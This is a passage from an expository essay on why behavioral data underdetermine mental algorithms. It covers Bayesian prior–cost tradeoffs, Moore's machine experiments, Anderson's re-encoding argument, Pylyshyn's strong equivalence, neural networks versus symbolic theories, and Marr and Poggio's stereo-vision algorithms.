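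Suppose the doctors work where A is four times as common as B and the infections are equally harmful. Then conditions change, so that A is only as common as B but four times as harmful. The best threshold is still 4, so Moreau has nothing to relearn. Khan has to revise both the prior and the estimate of harm, and will make some wrong choices for a while unless the two revisions cancel out at every moment. If Khan noticed the change in frequency first, the threshold would fall from 4 to 1, then climb back to 4 once Khan noticed that A had become more harmful. A temporary shift like this would be evidence that a person keeps track of priors and harms separately. Its absence would suggest a learned policy, although it could also mean that the two revisions cancelled out throughout.

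Sohn and Jazayeri ran the test on two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained in Bayesian terms. In interval timing, people time a response to match a duration. In visuomotor rotation, the experimenter rotates a cursor's path relative to the hand controlling it, and people must correct their aim. The timing results supported the Bayesian account, but the rotation results did not.

The most natural explanation for the difference is that people learn the two tasks differently. In the timing task, they build internal models of which durations to expect and what errors cost. In the rotation task, they may simply adjust their aim until it works. Bayesian theory had seemed to explain both tasks before this test, so its fit to people's settled behavior had not shown that they represent priors and costs. Their behavior just after the switch was more informative, because a person with two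 internal models has to change them then, while a person with only a policy has no such models to change.

### Varying the noise

Many experiments ask people to estimate a quantity rather than choose between two options. In these experiments, researchers can also separate priors from costs by varying how clearly people can perceive the stimulus.

People who throw a ball or slide a puck toward a target may fall short because they expect targets to be nearer, or because throwing harder takes more effort. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) fitted a model to simulated data from such tasks and found that estimates of the average distance people expected and of the asymmetry of their cost function were strongly correlated, so a change in one could largely make up for a change in the other.

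A simple case shows why varying the noise helps. Suppose someone points at targets to the left or right of center, but on average moves only 90% of the way. This person may expect targets near the center. If the prior is a bell curve around the center, with nine times the variance of the noise in perception, the person minimizes the average squared error by moving 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the apparent distance. Alternatively, the person may have no expectations about the target, but movement takes effort. A person who minimizes the average squared error plus one-ninth of the squared length of the movement will also move 90% of the apparent distance. If the noise stays the same, both explanations predict the same response to whatever the person sees on each trial, and therefore the same scatter.

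Now the experimenter blurs the targets, quadrupling the variance of the noise. A person who relies on expectations should trust the blurred image less and move only 9/(9 + 4), or about 69%, of the apparent distance, while a person who is saving effort should still move 90% of it.

In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) found that data with several levels of perceptual uncertainty can separate priors from effort costs. They reanalyzed a variety of published experiments on visually guided behavior. The best-fitting cost functions were always asymmetrical, and most included a cost for effort. Squared error, which modelers very often assume, was never the best fit. In most tasks, the inferred priors were close to the actual distribution of the stimuli. This partly answers Jones and Love, because an experimenter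 knows that distribution and can check the prior against it.

### When a perceptual model is identifiable

The same method may not work without assuming particular formulas for the prior and for perception. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) warned that researchers trusted Bayesian models to recover hidden priors and costs, even though different combinations can produce indistinguishable results. Hahn and colleagues have since worked out mathematically when this happens.

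They consider a person who estimates a single quantity, such as the tilt of a line. The senses register some tilts more precisely than others, and the Fisher information, *J*(*θ*), measures this precision at tilt *θ*. The penalty for an error is its size raised to some power *p*. Doubling the error makes the penalty 4 times as large when *p* = 2 and 256 times as large when *p* = 8.

If the noise in perception is small and the same on every trial, an experimenter can recover *J* from how much the responses to neighboring tilts overlap. An experimenter who also knows *p* can recover the prior from people's biases. But if *p* is unknown, a model with exponent *p*₁ is indistinguishable from one with exponent *p*₂ whose prior is

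prior₂(*θ*) ∝ prior₁(*θ*) × *J*(*θ*)^((*p*₂ − *p*₁)/4).

Suppose people register vertical lines with four times the precision of diagonal ones. Then someone who thinks all tilts are equally likely and minimizes the squared error behaves just like someone who thinks vertical lines are twice as likely as diagonal ones and minimizes the fourth power of the error. If precision were the same for all tilts, an experimenter could recover a person's prior over tilts without knowing their loss function.

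A second noise level removes the ambiguity for almost all models, because different combinations of prior and cost usually predict different changes in bias as the noise grows. The experimenter can vary the noise by changing the contrast of the stimulus or how long it is visible, and does not need to know how large the noise is at either level. The proof depends on several conditions:

- The person really does behave as a Bayesian observer, estimating one continuous quantity.
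- The cost depends only on the size of the error, and not on its direction or on the true value.
- The noise is small at both levels, and there are enough trials.
- Changing the noise leaves the relative precision for different stimuli as it was.

In simulations, some of these conditions could be relaxed. The method still worked with realistic amounts of noise, and sometimes when relative precision changed with the noise. Asymmetrical costs remain an open problem for the theory, and Niehues and colleagues found them in every dataset they examined.

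Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, had reported an early form of the result, which also covered tasks where people compare two stimuli. According to the later paper, these tasks require three noise levels if people perceive both stimuli noisily, and two if they perceive one almost perfectly.

Hahn and colleagues tested the theory on published data in which people reproduced the tilt of a pattern shown for between 20 milliseconds and a second. With 2,000 trials at a single exposure time, the best and worst values of *p* usually differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, a measure of fit. When the same number of trials was divided between two exposure times with very different noise levels, the difference could exceed 20. The full set of nearly 10,000 trials favored a high *p*, such as 8, and a nearly uniform prior, which matched the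 stimuli in the experiment. People were more precise near vertical and horizontal, so by the formula above, a researcher who assumed squared error at one noise level would have wrongly concluded that people expected those tilts less often than diagonal ones.

Interval timing is an exception to the theorem. Models of timing often assume Weber's law, under which the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the duration, and a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, an experimenter can't identify the prior and the exponent separately, no matter how many noise levels they use. Hahn and colleagues found in simulations that changing the distribution of stimuli would solve this, for example by first getting people used to durations that cluster around two values.

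Exceptions like this have "measure zero" among the possible models, meaning that a model drawn at random has no chance of being one. But the calculation treats the prior and the precision as independent. In a real perceptual system they may well be related, because evolution or learning has probably adjusted both to the same environment. Exceptional cases can also matter in practice. Researchers adopted the timing model, for example, because it describes people well.

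### Changes that separate beliefs from goals

Varying the noise would not help with Khan and Lund. Their costs depend on which infection the patient has, which the second condition of the theorem rules out. A less reliable test would produce strong evidence less often, but both doctors would still require evidence of more than 4 to 1 before they gave drug B. Other changes to the task have different effects on the two thresholds:

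| Change | Khan's threshold | Lund's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| The test becomes less reliable | 4 | 4 |
| Each doctor doubles the prior odds of A | 8 | 8 |
| Each doctor doubles the relative harm of untreated A | 8 | 8 |
| Both learn that A and B are equally common | 1 | 4 |
| Both learn that A and B are equally harmful | 4 | 1 |

To distinguish the doctors, the experimenter therefore has to replace the prior or the costs with known values. Merely strengthening a belief or raising the stakes is not enough, because it multiplies both thresholds by the same factor. If the doctors learn that the infections are equally common, Khan no longer has a reason to be cautious about drug B, but Lund's reason is unaffected.

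We could also tell the doctors apart by asking them how likely each infection is, if they reported their beliefs accurately. After a result that favors B by 3 to 1, Khan should report a 57% chance of A and Lund 25%. But people may not report the probabilities that guide their choices. According to Xue and Rahnev, comparisons of models of perceptual decisions have so far favored models in which confidence follows the strength of the evidence and isn't computed with Bayes' rule.

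Changing the prior or the task can also change the likelihood. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports experiments in which people estimated or compared numbers of items. Their perception became less precise when the numbers came from a wider range, and its precision also depended on whether they were estimating or comparing. An experimenter who changes the prior therefore has to measure the likelihood again, or they may mistake a change in perception for a change in belief or goals.

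Xue and Rahnev propose an experiment in which people judge the tilt of a pattern under every combination of four priors, four reward structures and four levels of contrast, for 64 conditions in all. They want to find out whether people explicitly use Bayes' rule, but the design would also help to separate beliefs from goals. If people fully adopted the stated frequencies and rewards, the product of the two would fix the threshold in every condition, leaving a modeler nothing to adjust. But if every threshold were one and a half times the predicted value, the choices in all 64 conditions could mean either that people had kept some of their old belief that one answer is more common, or that they privately cared more about getting that answer right.

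## Why one record of behavior fits many algorithms

An observer who knows exactly which function a system computes still has to find out how the system computes it. For example, three people might add 47 and 38 in different ways. The first adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The second starts at 47 and counts up 38 places. The third has a printed table of sums for the numbers 0 to 99 and reads the entry where row 47 meets column 38. All three answer 85, and they would also agree on the other 9,999 pairs of numbers in the table.

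In Marr's terms, the three methods use different algorithms on different representations. The first works on digits, the second on whole numbers in order, and the third on positions in a grid. An observer who sees only the questions and answers has no reason to prefer any of the three.

### What experiments from outside can settle

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an observer can learn about a machine without opening it. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input determine the next state, and each state has an output. The observer chooses the inputs and watches the outputs.

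Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. For example, if a box has a button and a lamp that has stayed dark for 1,000 presses, the lamp may be disconnected, or the box may be counting the presses and about to light it on the next one.

If the observer knows that the box has at most 50 states, however, 50 presses are enough to establish whether the lamp will ever light. With only one button, each state always leads to the same next state, so once the box returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself forever. This must happen within 50 presses. Moore found a similar limit for machines with many possible inputs. If two machines have at most *n* states each, and some sequence of inputs beginning at their starting states can tell them apart, then a sequence of no more than 2*n* − 1 inputs can do it.

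If a technician knows the maximum number of states a machine can have, a finite set of correct sums can prove that it adds numbers of any length, which the sums alone cannot. Suppose the machine takes in two numbers one column at a time, from the right, and shows one digit of the total after each column. It has to keep track of the digit it is showing and whether to carry a 1, which takes 10 × 2 = 20 states. If the technician knows that the machine has no more than 20 states, and can reset it after each sum, then correct totals for the million pairs of numbers below 1,000 prove that it adds numbers of any length. These sums take the machine through 20 states that behave differently, so it can have no others, and they also check where every pair of digits leads from each state. Without the limit, the machine could have enough extra states to count the columns and go wrong at the fourth.

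Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a brain. Even a device with only 100 on-off switches can be in 2^100 states, which is more than 10^30.

Even with such a limit, experiments would not reveal everything about the inside of a machine. Someone could build an adding machine with 40 states, two copies of each of the original 20, that switched from one set of copies to the other after every column. No experiment on its inputs and outputs would reveal the duplicates. Moore showed that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, there is a smallest machine with the same behavior, and it is unique except for the names of its states. An experimenter can hope to recover this smallest machine, but could not learn from it how the real one gets from each state to the next, such as whether it finds 7 + 8 by counting or by looking it up in a table.

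### Anderson's re-encoding

Renaming states seems harmless in an adding machine but not in a mind, where the "name" of a state corresponds to its representation, and psychologists disagree about representations. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavior could not settle the dispute over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as descriptions.

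Anderson split a theory of any mental process into three operations. *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal state, *T* transforms this state into another, and *D* decodes the result into a response *R*:

*R* = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))).

Now take any reversible rule *f* for re-encoding the internal states, with *f*⁻¹ as the rule that undoes it. A second system can work entirely on the re-encoded states if it has these operations:

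- *E*\*: encode the stimulus as before, then apply *f*.
- *T*\*: undo *f*, apply *T*, redo *f*.
- *D*\*: undo *f*, then decode as before.

When the second system runs, every *f* meets an *f*⁻¹ and the two cancel:

*D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*E*(*S*))))))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))).

The responses are therefore identical for every stimulus. If the process applies *T* many times, the same cancellation occurs between successive applications.

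Counting up is a simple example. The internal state is a number, and *T* adds one. Let *f* replace each number *x* with 200 − *x*. The person who counts from 47 up to 85 has a double who starts at 153. To carry out *T*\*, the double decodes the state into an ordinary number, adds one and re-encodes the result. This lowers the state by one, so after 38 steps it has gone from 153 to 115, which decodes to 200 − 115, or 85.

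The rule *f* must give different states different codes. If it gave 47 and 48 the same code, it would have no inverse, and the double would make mistakes the original did not. Anderson also required that a computer could in principle carry out both *f* and its inverse. These conditions are mild enough to let a description stand in for a picture, for instance, as long as the description leaves nothing out.

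Response times do not obviously help, because the double goes through a matching state at every step. Each step may take the double longer, since it has to undo and redo *f*, but Anderson pointed out that a theorist can always suppose the double works faster. Ruling this out would require knowing the brain's actual speed, which psychologists did not know in 1978.

Anderson concluded that behavior can be used to test a representation only together with the processes that use it, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Beliefs and costs trade off in the same way for Khan and Lund. Representations belong to Marr's algorithmic level, so this argument limits what behavior can reveal about the algorithm itself, whereas Anderson's later pessimism was about the machinery that carries out the algorithm's steps.

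Anderson thought psychologists should keep building models. A model can still fail, and when it does, every equivalent model fails too. No model of the time came close to explaining all the results on mental imagery, and Anderson thought building one that did would be worth more than deciding whether images are pictures or descriptions.

### Is the double a real rival?

The double does not necessarily do more work than the original, even though *T*\* seems to require three operations where *T* needed one. Anderson argued that the formula only proves that a suitable *T*\* exists, and there may be a simpler way to get the same result. In the counting example, "undo, add one, redo" is equivalent to "subtract one", which is no harder than adding one.

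But this depends on *f*. Suppose *f* replaces each number with a random word from a code book. To get from the word for 47 to the word for 48, the double has to translate the first word back into a number, add one and look up the new word, unless it has memorized the whole sequence. Anderson accepted that if the double had no simpler method available, this would be a reason to reject it.

The double with the code book also contains the original algorithm. It counts up by ones and only translates before and after each count, so it is hardly a rival to the theory that the person counts. The double that subtracts is a better rival because it never adds one to anything, but it still needs 38 steps to add 38. Re-encoding changes the states but preserves the pattern of moves among them, so no choice of *f* could turn counting up into adding by columns or looking up the answer in a table. Anderson's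 construction therefore gives us no reason to think that an observer with more evidence than the answers alone couldn't tell these three methods apart.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, criticized the assumption that a reversible function maps the states of one theory onto those of its rival. He concluded that Anderson's theorem did not support the claims Anderson drew from it, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This criticism is right about the three ways of adding, but it is weaker for two theories whose states do match one for one, such as counting up and counting down.

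A further objection is that the double predicts nothing on its own. To find out what it will do, a theorist must work out what the original does and then choose *T*\* to match. Anderson replied that theorists often only feel that a representation implies a result, without deriving it, and that rigorous predictions always depend on assumptions about processes too. That is a good reason to credit the predictions to the representation and the processes together, but not to credit the double, which is only made to fit the results.

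### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought Anderson had misunderstood what psychological theories are about. A claim about the steps in someone's head is true or false even if no one yet knows how to test it. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) compared people who call such claims undecidable to a crank who insists that nobody can tell whether the earth is round or flat. Physicists don't doubt that atoms exist just because some other theory might fit the data, and Pylyshyn saw no reason for psychologists to adopt a different standard.

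Two systems have *weak equivalence* if they compute the same input-output function. They have *strong equivalence* if they compute it by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The three people adding 47 and 38 are weakly equivalent, but no two of them are strongly equivalent. *Cognitive modeling, symbolic* (Lewis, 1999) treats these as the two ends of a scale. At the weak end, a computer model matches only people's inputs and outputs, which shows that its method is sufficient for the task. At the strong end, the model also has to go through the same intermediate steps as a person, although the computer it runs on may be nothing like a brain.

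Pylyshyn argued that psychologists want strong equivalence. If they only wanted to predict behavior, much of their work would already be done. For instance, Pylyshyn (1998) points out in *What is Cognitive Science?* that we can predict that people who fall off a building will accelerate at roughly 10 meters per second every second.

A researcher can get evidence about the steps by looking at how time or effort changes with the input. Pylyshyn regarded response time as more than just another output, since it can indicate how much work went into the answer. He called such comparisons relative complexity evidence and, according to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, considered them the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same behavior.

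The three ways of adding respond differently to a change in the numbers:

| Sum | Adding by columns | Counting up from the first number | Looking up a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 + 13 | 2 columns, no carry | 13 counts | 1 lookup |
| 41 + 38 | 2 columns, no carry | 38 counts | 1 lookup |
| 47 + 13 | 2 columns, 1 carry | 13 counts | 1 lookup |
| 47 + 38 | 2 columns, 1 carry | 38 counts | 1 lookup |

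A person who adds by columns should be slower on the last two sums, which involve a carry. Someone who counts should be slower whenever the second number is 38. If each count takes a fifth of a second, the 25 extra counts add 5 seconds. Someone who uses the table should take about the same time on all four. The observer doesn't need to know in advance how long a carry or a count takes, because the three methods should produce different patterns of response times.

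These four sums can distinguish the three methods if we assume that the person uses one of them and that the time reflects the number of steps. They do not distinguish counting up from counting down in the re-encoded numbers, since both take 38 steps, and they do not rule out methods that are not on the list. This matters in practice because psychologists often took response times that rise in a straight line as a sign that people check items one at a time. Townsend (1990) notes in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that checking several items at once can produce the same line, although stronger timing tests can separate the two.

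Researchers can also be wrong about which steps take time. Early psycholinguists expected sentences to be harder to understand when linguists needed more grammatical rules to derive them. Pylyshyn recalls the "decisive failure" of this idea, known as the derivational theory of complexity. The failure was evidence against one way of connecting grammar with mental processing, but it did not show whether the grammar was wrong.

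### The functional architecture

A prediction about time also depends on what the system can do in a single step. The person with the table can turn straight to row 47. If another person has the same 10,000 entries in one long list, starting with 0 + 0, and has to read them in order, 47 + 38 will take far longer than 2 + 3 because it is the 4,739th entry. Both people are looking up a table, but their times follow different patterns because only the first has direct access to any entry as a basic operation.

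Pylyshyn uses the term *functional architecture* for the fixed set of basic operations that a mind or machine provides. An algorithm combines these operations, somewhat as a program combines the commands of a programming language. Strong equivalence requires two systems to have the same architecture as well, because otherwise there is no fact about whether they take the same steps.

Whether Anderson's double does more work than the original also depends on the architecture. It does if translating to and from the code book takes several basic operations, but not if "undo, add one, redo" is itself a basic operation. A theorist can defend the double by assuming whatever operations it needs, but those operations must then be available, at the same speeds, for everything else the person does. If someone can translate into the code instantly while adding, we should expect them to translate just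 as fast in other tasks.

Lewis describes a research program built on this constraint. A *cognitive architecture*, such as Anderson's own ACT-R, is a computer system with a fixed set of mechanisms, and researchers use it to model many tasks with as few changes as possible. A model of short-term memory that explains how people repeat a list in order should also explain how they recall it in any order and how they recognize its items. Many architectures could probably still do this, but far fewer than could fit one task.

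### Cognitive penetrability

*Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) offers a way to tell whether a pattern in behavior comes from the architecture, which it defines as whatever new beliefs and goals do not directly change. Learning a fact does not change the architecture, and deciding to take a drug or practice a skill for years could change it only indirectly.

Pylyshyn illustrates the distinction with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short pulse, except after a certain pattern of long and short ones. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which two short pulses stand for *i* and one stands for *e*, so the regularity comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*" and not from a particular circuit. The same box could send words in another language, and the regularity would disappear without any change to the wiring.

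People's behavior can likewise reflect what they know rather than how their minds work. Pylyshyn's test for this is whether a response is *cognitively penetrable*, meaning that it changes when the person's beliefs or goals change, in a way that makes sense given the new ones. The architecture alone cannot explain such a response. Pylyshyn used the test to argue that in many experiments on mental images, people were acting out what they believed would happen if they saw the real thing.

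Suppose that someone takes longer to add 38 than to add 13. This person may recall both sums from memory but pause longer on the larger number, believing that a careful adder should. An experimenter could say that only speed matters and reward it. If the difference then disappears, it depended partly on the person's goals and did not reflect a fixed limit. The person may have dropped an unnecessary pause or switched from counting to another method.

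The test is more informative when a response changes than when it stays the same. A response that does not change under one instruction might change under another that nobody has tried. Even a response that no belief could alter might come from several basic operations that always run together, so passing the test does not prove that the response comes from a single operation.

### Added delays

Deliberate delays can make timing evidence misleading. Someone who looks up the answer to 47 + 38 at once could wait a fifth of a second for every unit in the smaller number before saying 85. The wait would be 7.6 seconds, as long as 38 counts would take, and similar delays on other sums could match the times of someone who always counts. Programmers also control timing to hide information. They try to make the running time of cryptographic software independent of the secret key so that attackers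 cannot learn the key by timing the program.

Pylyshyn replies that psychologists wouldn't treat the two explanations as equally good. Nearly everyone would prefer a theory in which the response times follow from the number of operations to one that calculates them from an equation. The counting theory explains why the time rises with the size of the number, whereas the delays in the other theory could just as easily have been chosen to make it fall.

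We have good reason to believe that an ordinary person is counting, because we know of nothing that would have given people such delays. But this argument rests on plausibility, so it fails when someone has a motive to disguise the computation. A deliberate delay may be cognitively penetrable, so a reward for speed could expose it. A delay built into the architecture would remain despite the reward, and the observer would need a different kind of evidence.

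### Symbols and neural networks

Pylyshyn also distinguished following a rule from conforming to one. Planets conform to the laws of motion without representing them. The visual system works as though most surfaces were smooth, but nobody supposes that it reads this assumption from a stored list. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, uses explicit beliefs about criminals to interpret a clue. For Pylyshyn, a system follows an explicit rule only if it contains an expression of the rule whose parts correspond to real features of the system.

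For decades, many cognitive scientists believed that human thought must involve explicit rules and symbols, because nothing else seemed able to produce human behavior. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this case against *neural networks*, systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, since it applies the same rule to the same words in a different order, but the networks of the time did not have it automatically.

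Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this kind of evidence no longer supports a symbolic algorithm. They consider three abilities:

- *Compositionality* is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have met in training.
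- *Productivity* is the ability to produce and understand structures one has never encountered. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated in one analysis had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
- Useful *inductive biases* are tendencies that favor some generalizations over others and so allow a learner to manage with few examples. If someone learns that "1, 2 → 3" is valid and guesses that "3, 4 → 5" is too, they have a bias toward thinking about the number line.

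Networks used to do badly on the last of these. Researchers have improved them with *meta-learning*, in which a network practices on many small learning problems and gets better at learning new ones. After such training, a network can learn simple artificial languages from a few examples, a task that had seemed to require symbols.

The older argument assumed that people have these abilities and that only a symbolic algorithm could produce them. The networks cast doubt on the second assumption. They are a more troubling counterexample than Anderson's double because they acquired the behavior when engineers trained them to predict text or solve problems. Nobody built them by re-encoding the states of a symbolic theory of the mind.

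People may still use symbolic algorithms. If one person adds by looking up answers in a table, that is no evidence that another person doesn't carry digits. Griffiths and colleagues allow that even a network may have learned to implement a traditional symbolic system, though it may also work in a completely different way. They think the truth is probably somewhere in between.

People and networks are not even weakly equivalent. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas a human learner needs an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Griffiths and colleagues also report that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead a model to give unsafe answers. These differences matter less to their argument than they may seem to, because a system that has an ability without using symbols is evidence against the claim that the ability requires them, even if the system differs from people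 in other ways.

They propose resolving this with Marr's levels. The networks they discuss learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which have symbolic structure. A grammar or a logic may therefore be the right description, at the computational level, of the problem that both people and networks solve, while the algorithms both use may only approximate it and contain no explicit rules. On this view, when symbolic theories successfully predicted what people say and infer, researchers took this as evidence about the steps people follow, but it was evidence about the problem they solve.

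It is plausible that people, like networks, approximate symbolic behavior without built-in rules, but the evidence is weaker for people than for networks. The networks show that people might work this way. To show that people actually do, researchers would need something like strong equivalence, and the timing evidence that Pylyshyn relied on is hard to apply to networks. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, goes through the same number of layers for each piece of text it produces, whether the sum is 2 + 3 or 47 + 38. If it answers in a single piece, its response time reveals almost nothing about how hard the sum was.

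Griffiths and colleagues therefore call for tasks that differ from anything in the training data, and for comparisons of errors, uncertainty, response times and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy. In some comparisons, networks already fit behavior better than purely symbolic models do. People often depart from strict rules when they combine new instructions, and networks trained by meta-learning have captured the variety of people's answers better than models that apply the rules perfectly.

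## How errors and breakdowns tell algorithms apart

Every correct method of addition gives 85 for 47 + 38, but the methods go wrong in different ways. A person who adds by columns and forgets to carry will answer 75. A person who counts up from 47 and misses a count will answer 84. A person with a printed table might read the row above the right one and also answer 84, so that answer alone would not show whether someone counted or used the table. A few hundred answers probably would, because counting up by 38 gives someone about three times as many chances to slip as counting up by 13, whereas both sums are equally easy to look up.

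In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr argued that psychophysics bears most directly on algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach the limits of their performance or lack critical information. People usually remember him for the computational level, which he stressed because others had neglected it, but his main example of what psychophysics can do was about algorithms. Behavioral evidence had persuaded him and Poggio to replace an algorithm they had published with another that solved the same problem.

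### Two algorithms for stereo vision

In 1960, the vision researcher Bela Julesz devised the random-dot stereogram, a pair of images that isolates the problem of how the visual system matches the images in the two eyes. A computer fills the left image with random dots and copies it to make the right image. It then shifts a square patch in the middle of the copy slightly to the left and fills the gap with new random dots. Neither image contains a visible shape, but when each eye sees its own image, a square seems to float in front of the background.

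People can therefore match the images without recognizing anything in them, even though nearly all the possible pairs of dots are false matches. Marr and Poggio's two rules, that each dot has one partner and that depth varies smoothly, specify the right pairs but not how to find them.

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, proposed a network with a cell for every possible match. Each cell stands for a position and a *disparity*, which is the offset between the two partners. The algorithm works as follows:

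1. Switch on every cell that pairs a dot in one image with a dot in the other, including the false matches.
2. For each cell, count the active cells nearby with the same disparity, and subtract a penalty for each active cell that would give one of its dots a different partner.
3. Switch the cell on if the total reaches a threshold, and off if it does not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pattern settles.

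In symbols, a cell's next state is

*C*ₙ₊₁ = 1 if *S*ₙ − *εO*ₙ + *C*₀ ≥ *θ*, and 0 otherwise,

where *S*ₙ is the number of active supporters, *O*ₙ the number of active rivals, *C*₀ the cell's starting state, *ε* the size of the penalty and *θ* the threshold. The support implements the smoothness rule, and the penalty implements the rule of one partner per dot.

Suppose *ε* = 2 and *θ* = 3. A correct match with nine supporters and three rivals has a total of 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, so it stays on. A false match with five supporters and three rivals has a total of 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so it goes off. Correct matches that had it as a rival receive a smaller penalty in the next round.

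In a demonstration by Marr, the network produced the floating square from a disordered start after 14 rounds. Dots filled half of each image in that example, but the algorithm also succeeded when they filled less than 5%. Marr still left open whether the brain uses this algorithm or a simpler one that scans the images serially, partly because nobody knew how much eye movements matter.

A year later, Marr and Poggio (1977), in *A Theory of Human Stereo Vision*, proposed a very different algorithm, which they published in final form in 1979 as *A Computational Theory of Human Stereo Vision*. It works from coarse to fine:

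1. Filter each image with masks of four sizes. Wide masks keep only broad changes in brightness, and narrow masks keep fine detail.
2. Find the *zero-crossings* in each filtered image, where its value changes sign. These roughly correspond to edges.
3. For each mask size, match zero-crossings that change sign in the same direction, considering only disparities up to about the width of the mask's central region.
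4. Use the matches from the wide masks to turn the eyes until the two images of a surface nearly line up. The remaining disparities are then small enough for the narrow masks.
5. Store the resulting matches in a temporary memory, which Marr and Poggio called the 2½-D sketch.

The cooperative network starts with many false matches and eliminates them, while the coarse-to-fine algorithm mostly avoids them. Its wide masks produce few zero-crossings, so there is seldom more than one candidate match within range. Its narrow masks produce many zero-crossings, but the algorithm searches only a small range for each.

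### Where the algorithms fail

Both algorithms can find the square in an ordinary random-dot stereogram, so people's ability to see it does not favor either. Marr and Poggio relied on more unusual findings, several of them from Julesz's work:

- People can see depth when one image is badly out of focus. Blur removes the individual dots that the cooperative network matches, but leaves the broad pattern that the wide masks detect.
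- Some people can see depth when one image is 15% larger than the other. The enlargement makes disparity change steadily across the image, so neighboring correct matches often differ in disparity and do not support each other in the network. The coarse-to-fine algorithm can line up one region at a time and store the results.
- People can see depth in the coarse pattern even when the fine details of the two images conflict. This makes sense if the visual system matches each scale separately, but the network has only one scale.
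- Eye movements seem to be important when disparities are large. The coarse-to-fine algorithm needs them, and the network does not.

Another finding fits both algorithms. In 1967, Derek Fender and Julesz held two images steady on people's retinas and slowly pulled them apart. People who had already fused the images continued to see depth up to a disparity of about two degrees. Once they lost the depth, they could not recover it until the disparity fell to about a tenth of a degree. The cooperative network behaves similarly, because active cells help keep each other on. But a memory would also preserve a match that the visual system could no longer find from scratch. Marr and Poggio therefore proposed further experiments to test whether fusion requires cooperation at all.

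Marr claimed only that the coarse-to-fine algorithm was roughly the one people use. Eric Grimson's program, described in *A Computer Implementation of a Theory of Human Stereo Vision*, implemented the algorithm and supported the claim that it is sufficient for the task. But Poggio acknowledged in 1981 that nobody had yet analyzed any part of vision at all three levels.

Later research kept the idea of several scales but challenged many of the details. John Mayhew and John Frisby argued in 1981 that people match peaks in the filtered images as well as zero-crossings. In 1995, Harvey Smallman reported that fine detail can resolve an ambiguous match at a coarse scale, which reverses the algorithm's coarse-to-fine order. Models of stereo vision now often start from cells in the visual cortex that respond to particular disparities, which physiologists had been studying since the 1960s. Jenny Read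 notes in her overview *Stereo Vision, Models of* that researchers know much more about how neurons extract disparity than about how the brain turns it into perceived depth.

Comparing the two algorithms could not test the theory they shared. For example, both used the rule that each dot has only one partner, which relies on surfaces generally being opaque. If that rule were wrong for human vision, both algorithms would be wrong in the same way. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* argues that such rules trade effectiveness against flexibility, and that the best balance may differ between species and situations.

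### The size of errors

Errors can also be evidence about representations. We can describe a surface's orientation by its *slant*, how far it leans away from the viewer, and its *tilt*, the direction in which it leans. Another common method is to give two gradients, which measure how quickly depth changes horizontally and vertically. Marr reports that Stevens (1979) concluded from psychophysical experiments that people represent slant and tilt. The participants' errors were about the same size over a wide range of orientations, so Stevens also inferred that people represent the angles themselves and not their sines, cosines or tangents.

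If the visual system stored the cosine of a surface's slant with a typical error of 0.01, its estimate of the slant would be off by about 3 degrees for a surface slanted at 10 degrees, but only about 0.6 degrees for one slanted at 80 degrees. If it stored the sine, the pattern would reverse. Only a system that stored the angle itself would make errors of the same size for both surfaces.

This assumes that the error in the stored quantity is always about the same size. A system that stored cosines more precisely for small slants could also produce uniform errors in the angle. Anderson's re-encoding argument still applies, because a change in how precisely the system stores a quantity can make up for a change in what it stores. But angles are the simpler explanation unless there is a reason to expect precision to vary in just that way.

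### Finding a test that separates the candidates

To tell algorithms apart by their errors, a researcher lists the algorithms a system might use, finds inputs on which they would fail differently, and tests the system on those inputs. Choosing the right inputs matters more than having many of them. A few stereograms with one blurred image could separate Marr and Poggio's algorithms, even though thousands of ordinary stereograms would not.

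The method ranks only the candidates that someone has thought of. In early 1976, no one was considering the coarse-to-fine algorithm, and the cooperative network might have looked like the best candidate if its only competitors had been worse. Evidence against a candidate usually lasts longer than a favorable ranking. People's tolerance of blur will count against the original network whatever algorithms are invented later, although a defender could modify the network to match blurred copies of both images.

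### Visual search and binding in AI models

Researchers now use the same approach on *vision-language models*, AI systems that take in images as well as text. Many of the tests come from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, called distractors. People find a green circle among red circles almost at once, however many red circles there are, an effect known as pop-out. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts usually takes longer with each added item, because neither color nor shape alone identifies the target.

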